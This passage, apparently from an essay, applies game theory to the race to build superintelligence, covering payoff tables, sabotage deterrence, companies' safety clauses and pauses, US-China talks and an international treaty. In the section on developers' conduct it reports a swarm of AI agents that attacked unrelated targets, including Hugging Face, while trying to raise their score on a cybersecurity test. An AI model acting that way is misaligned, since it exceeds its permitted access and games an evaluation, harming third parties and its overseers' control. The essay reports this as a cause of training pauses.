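But they may not agree about the risk. Suppose A puts it at 30 percent and B at 5 percent. Each expects these payoffs for itself:

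| | A, which expects a 30% risk | B, which expects a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3 | 3 |
| It rushes alone | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| Only the other rushes | −3 | −0.5 |
| Both rush | −2.3 | 0.45 |

B does better by rushing, whatever A does. A would much rather that both waited, but it can see that B will rush, and A then gets −2.3 by rushing too and −3 by waiting. So both rush, and A joins a race that it thinks has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. The same happens if B is just as worried as A but A wrongly believes that B isn't.

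A joins the race only because its own rushing adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer raised the risk from 30 percent to 40 percent, A's expected payoff from rushing would be −3.4, and it would hold back even though B was racing. If A thought that B's project alone was certain to kill everyone, A's choice would make no difference. A developer that believes the doom argument therefore has a reason not to start a race, but no reason to drop out of one it can't stop.

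The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will think the risk is low enough to rush alone. If each has a 10 percent chance of thinking so, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three developers and 65 percent with ten. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to assume only that one capable group disagrees with them about the risk, and perhaps that others follow it out of fear. They don't have to assume that the people who build superintelligence expect to die.

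Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study the same choice between two states. Racing in their model carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. They vary how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. They find four kinds of outcome:

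| Name | Stable outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Both fear catastrophe more than anything they could lose to each other |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | They are nearly level, and each fears losing more than catastrophe |

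In this model, states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and they need less fear to do so when the winner's advantage is smaller. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier, provided other states believed it. The danger in the model is greatest when competitors are nearly level, which is worrying because the gaps between leading developers are small.

Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But officials make these decisions, and they may have other fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about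 what is safe.

### Preventive attack and mutual threat

A state that is losing the race could also attack before the leader wins. The reason would be the commitment problem from Fearon's account of war. The leader might promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave other countries alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose the leaders of state B value its current position at 100. They think state A has a 60 percent chance of building a superintelligence that obeys it, after which A could leave B with 10. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. B could instead wreck A's data centres, which would leave B with 80 if no war followed, but there is a 15 percent chance of a war that would leave it with nothing. Attacking is worth 0.85 × 80 = 68, so B attacks. If the chance of war were 50 percent, attacking would be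 worth only 40 and B would wait.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could restrain both sides. If each side expects the other to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world, neither gains much by trying. They compare the result to nuclear deterrence. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also outlined how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

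Deterrence works only if sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose A gets 100 by holding back, 150 by racing unhindered and 70 by racing if B wrecks its project. A does better to hold back only if it thinks B's chance of success is above 62.5 percent. If A could cut that chance to 40 percent by burying its data centres or spreading them out, it would race. But B might attack before that work was finished, so A's effort to protect itself could start a war.

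Past attacks on nuclear programmes are a mixed precedent for sabotaging a rival's AI project. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a larger war, but Iraq then hid its weapons programme and expanded it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what programs run inside it or how close those programs are to superintelligence. Spies might help, but a government that learned how far its rival had got could become more frightened.

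A threat of sabotage could slow a race in its early years, when projects are large, visible and hard to move. Relying on it at the end seems too dangerous, because each side would then have the most to lose by waiting and the least time to check whether an alarm was false. The threat also would not stop a state from building a misaligned AI slowly enough to reassure its rivals.

### What developers have done

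These models predict that a developer will hold back if it has a safe lead, expects others to hold back too or fears disaster enough. The companies' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause. Before using it, OpenAI had to confirm what the rival had done and conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the danger. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

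A company that uses such a clause is reasoning like A in the table of beliefs, which joins the race because its own haste adds nothing to the danger. That may be sensible for one company, but every company can reason the same way. For example, two developers might have safeguards that score 10 out of 10, while a third's score 4. If the two careful developers only have to stay ahead of the third, both can drop to 5, and if the third falls to 2, they can drop to 3, so the least careful company sets the standard for the others. Such clauses might also discourage carelessness, because a developer gains less by cutting safeguards if it expects others to do the same.

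In the summer of 2026, developers held back after alarming incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

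These pauses fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. But they were short and followed incidents the companies could not ignore, so they are weak evidence that developers would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced on November 30 that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

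Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The delay could therefore hurt the company's business considerably while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. But the estimate doesn't measure everything the delay was for, such as better security, which could stop thieves from stealing the model even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

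Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into better AI. Lifland predicts that this would have a larger effect if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require. During a wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's models, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

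Amodei explains acting alone by saying that good conduct can spread. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers, such as letting in outside evaluators. It is less plausible for slowing down, because rivals gain directly by not doing the same.

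*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate how much less one company's restraint achieves than a common rule. In its model, three developers compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each gains by arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. They pass through the final period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same research effort for everyone would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company slowed to that level, its rivals would slow only partway, and the industry would get only part of the benefit.

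Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that each year of safety research cuts the later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If research reduced the danger by much less, a long delay would be far less valuable. The comparison between one company and all of them is more convincing than the exact numbers, because a company that slows down alone leaves the prize to its rivals.

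Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every discovery immediately, since none of them could get ahead. Openness lowers the risk here too, but he points out that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

By this standard, the industry's largest agreement so far does little to slow AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five leading AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan notes, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits could still make later limits easier to agree on, because a company that can check on its rivals has less reason to suspect them.

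### Talks between the United States and China

A limit on American companies alone would leave China free to continue. Amodei says leading American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for long without losing its lead or reaching an agreement.

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned the next exchange for November, according to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

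If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, a quick explanation through the channel might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But the governments agreed only to exchange views and report incidents, and neither accepted a limit on what it may build. Talking can be enough in an assurance game, where each side mainly needs to know that the other will hold back. If either government still thinks it would gain by racing while the other holds back, they will also have to agree on inspections and penalties.

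### The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky and Soares think that only an international halt would be enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI stopped building more ambitious AIs, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on, so he calls for a treaty to shut down work on superintelligence everywhere. Their book suggests that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that research into more efficient AI methods should be banned. Countries in the treaty would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country with nuclear weapons.

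Yudkowsky's support for a treaty seems odd, because he expects superintelligences to cooperate easily but has written a book about how often people fail to. If people are so bad at coordination, it is unclear why every major power would obey a treaty for decades.

He can answer that a treaty is meant to solve this problem. The people in his examples of coordination failure are stuck because none of them can change the incentives for everyone. Governments can change them through inspections and penalties, without having to read one another's minds or trust one another's values. Yudkowsky and Soares need only show that a treaty is more likely to save people than an attempt to align a superintelligence on the first try, not that it is likely to work.

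That answer removes the contradiction, but the treaty's task would still be difficult. Nuclear weapons are a somewhat hopeful precedent. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Biological weapons are a worse precedent, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly ran the largest programme in history. That convention had no inspectors. An AI treaty could have them, and would also have the advantage that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But AI is far more useful in peacetime than either kind of weapon, so governments would have to give up much more to comply.

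The treaty would also get harder to enforce as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to train a given AI halved every year, a limit set a thousand times below the dangerous level would be safe for only about ten years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research behind the improvements, and research is much harder to inspect than data centres.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and that a pause would deprive people of great benefits, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to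 negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research but go as slowly as possible without losing.

Lifland's plan suits an assurance game, because a pause that sacrifices progress is better evidence of good intentions than a speech. The plan would be less effective if China's leaders thought the risk was small, since they could use the pause to catch up. The case for a treaty therefore depends heavily on whether both governments come to fear superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are right to spend so much effort on persuasion, but frightened governments might also accept a slower and more careful programme, which would weaken the claim that only a complete halt can work.

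Even a treaty that worked could be dangerous. Some critics fear that whoever enforced it would gain enormous power by deciding who may own computers and what scientists may study. Others, as Fudenberg and Koh note, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Both fears are reasonable, because a government could use chip inspections to spy on its opponents, and an exemption for one approved project would give the people who ran it a monopoly.

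Supporters can reply that a race would concentrate power much more. If AI stayed obedient, the winner could dominate every other country, whereas inspectors who could only forbid large training runs would not have a superintelligence of their own. The AI Futures Project tries to meet the objection directly with a plan that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

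These aims conflict. Armstrong and colleagues want fewer teams because extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous, and Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them. Spreading advanced AI would therefore raise the risk unless a common limit restrained all the new competitors. A body that could enforce such a limit would itself need close supervision, with several countries sharing control of the inspections and none able to exempt its own laboratories.
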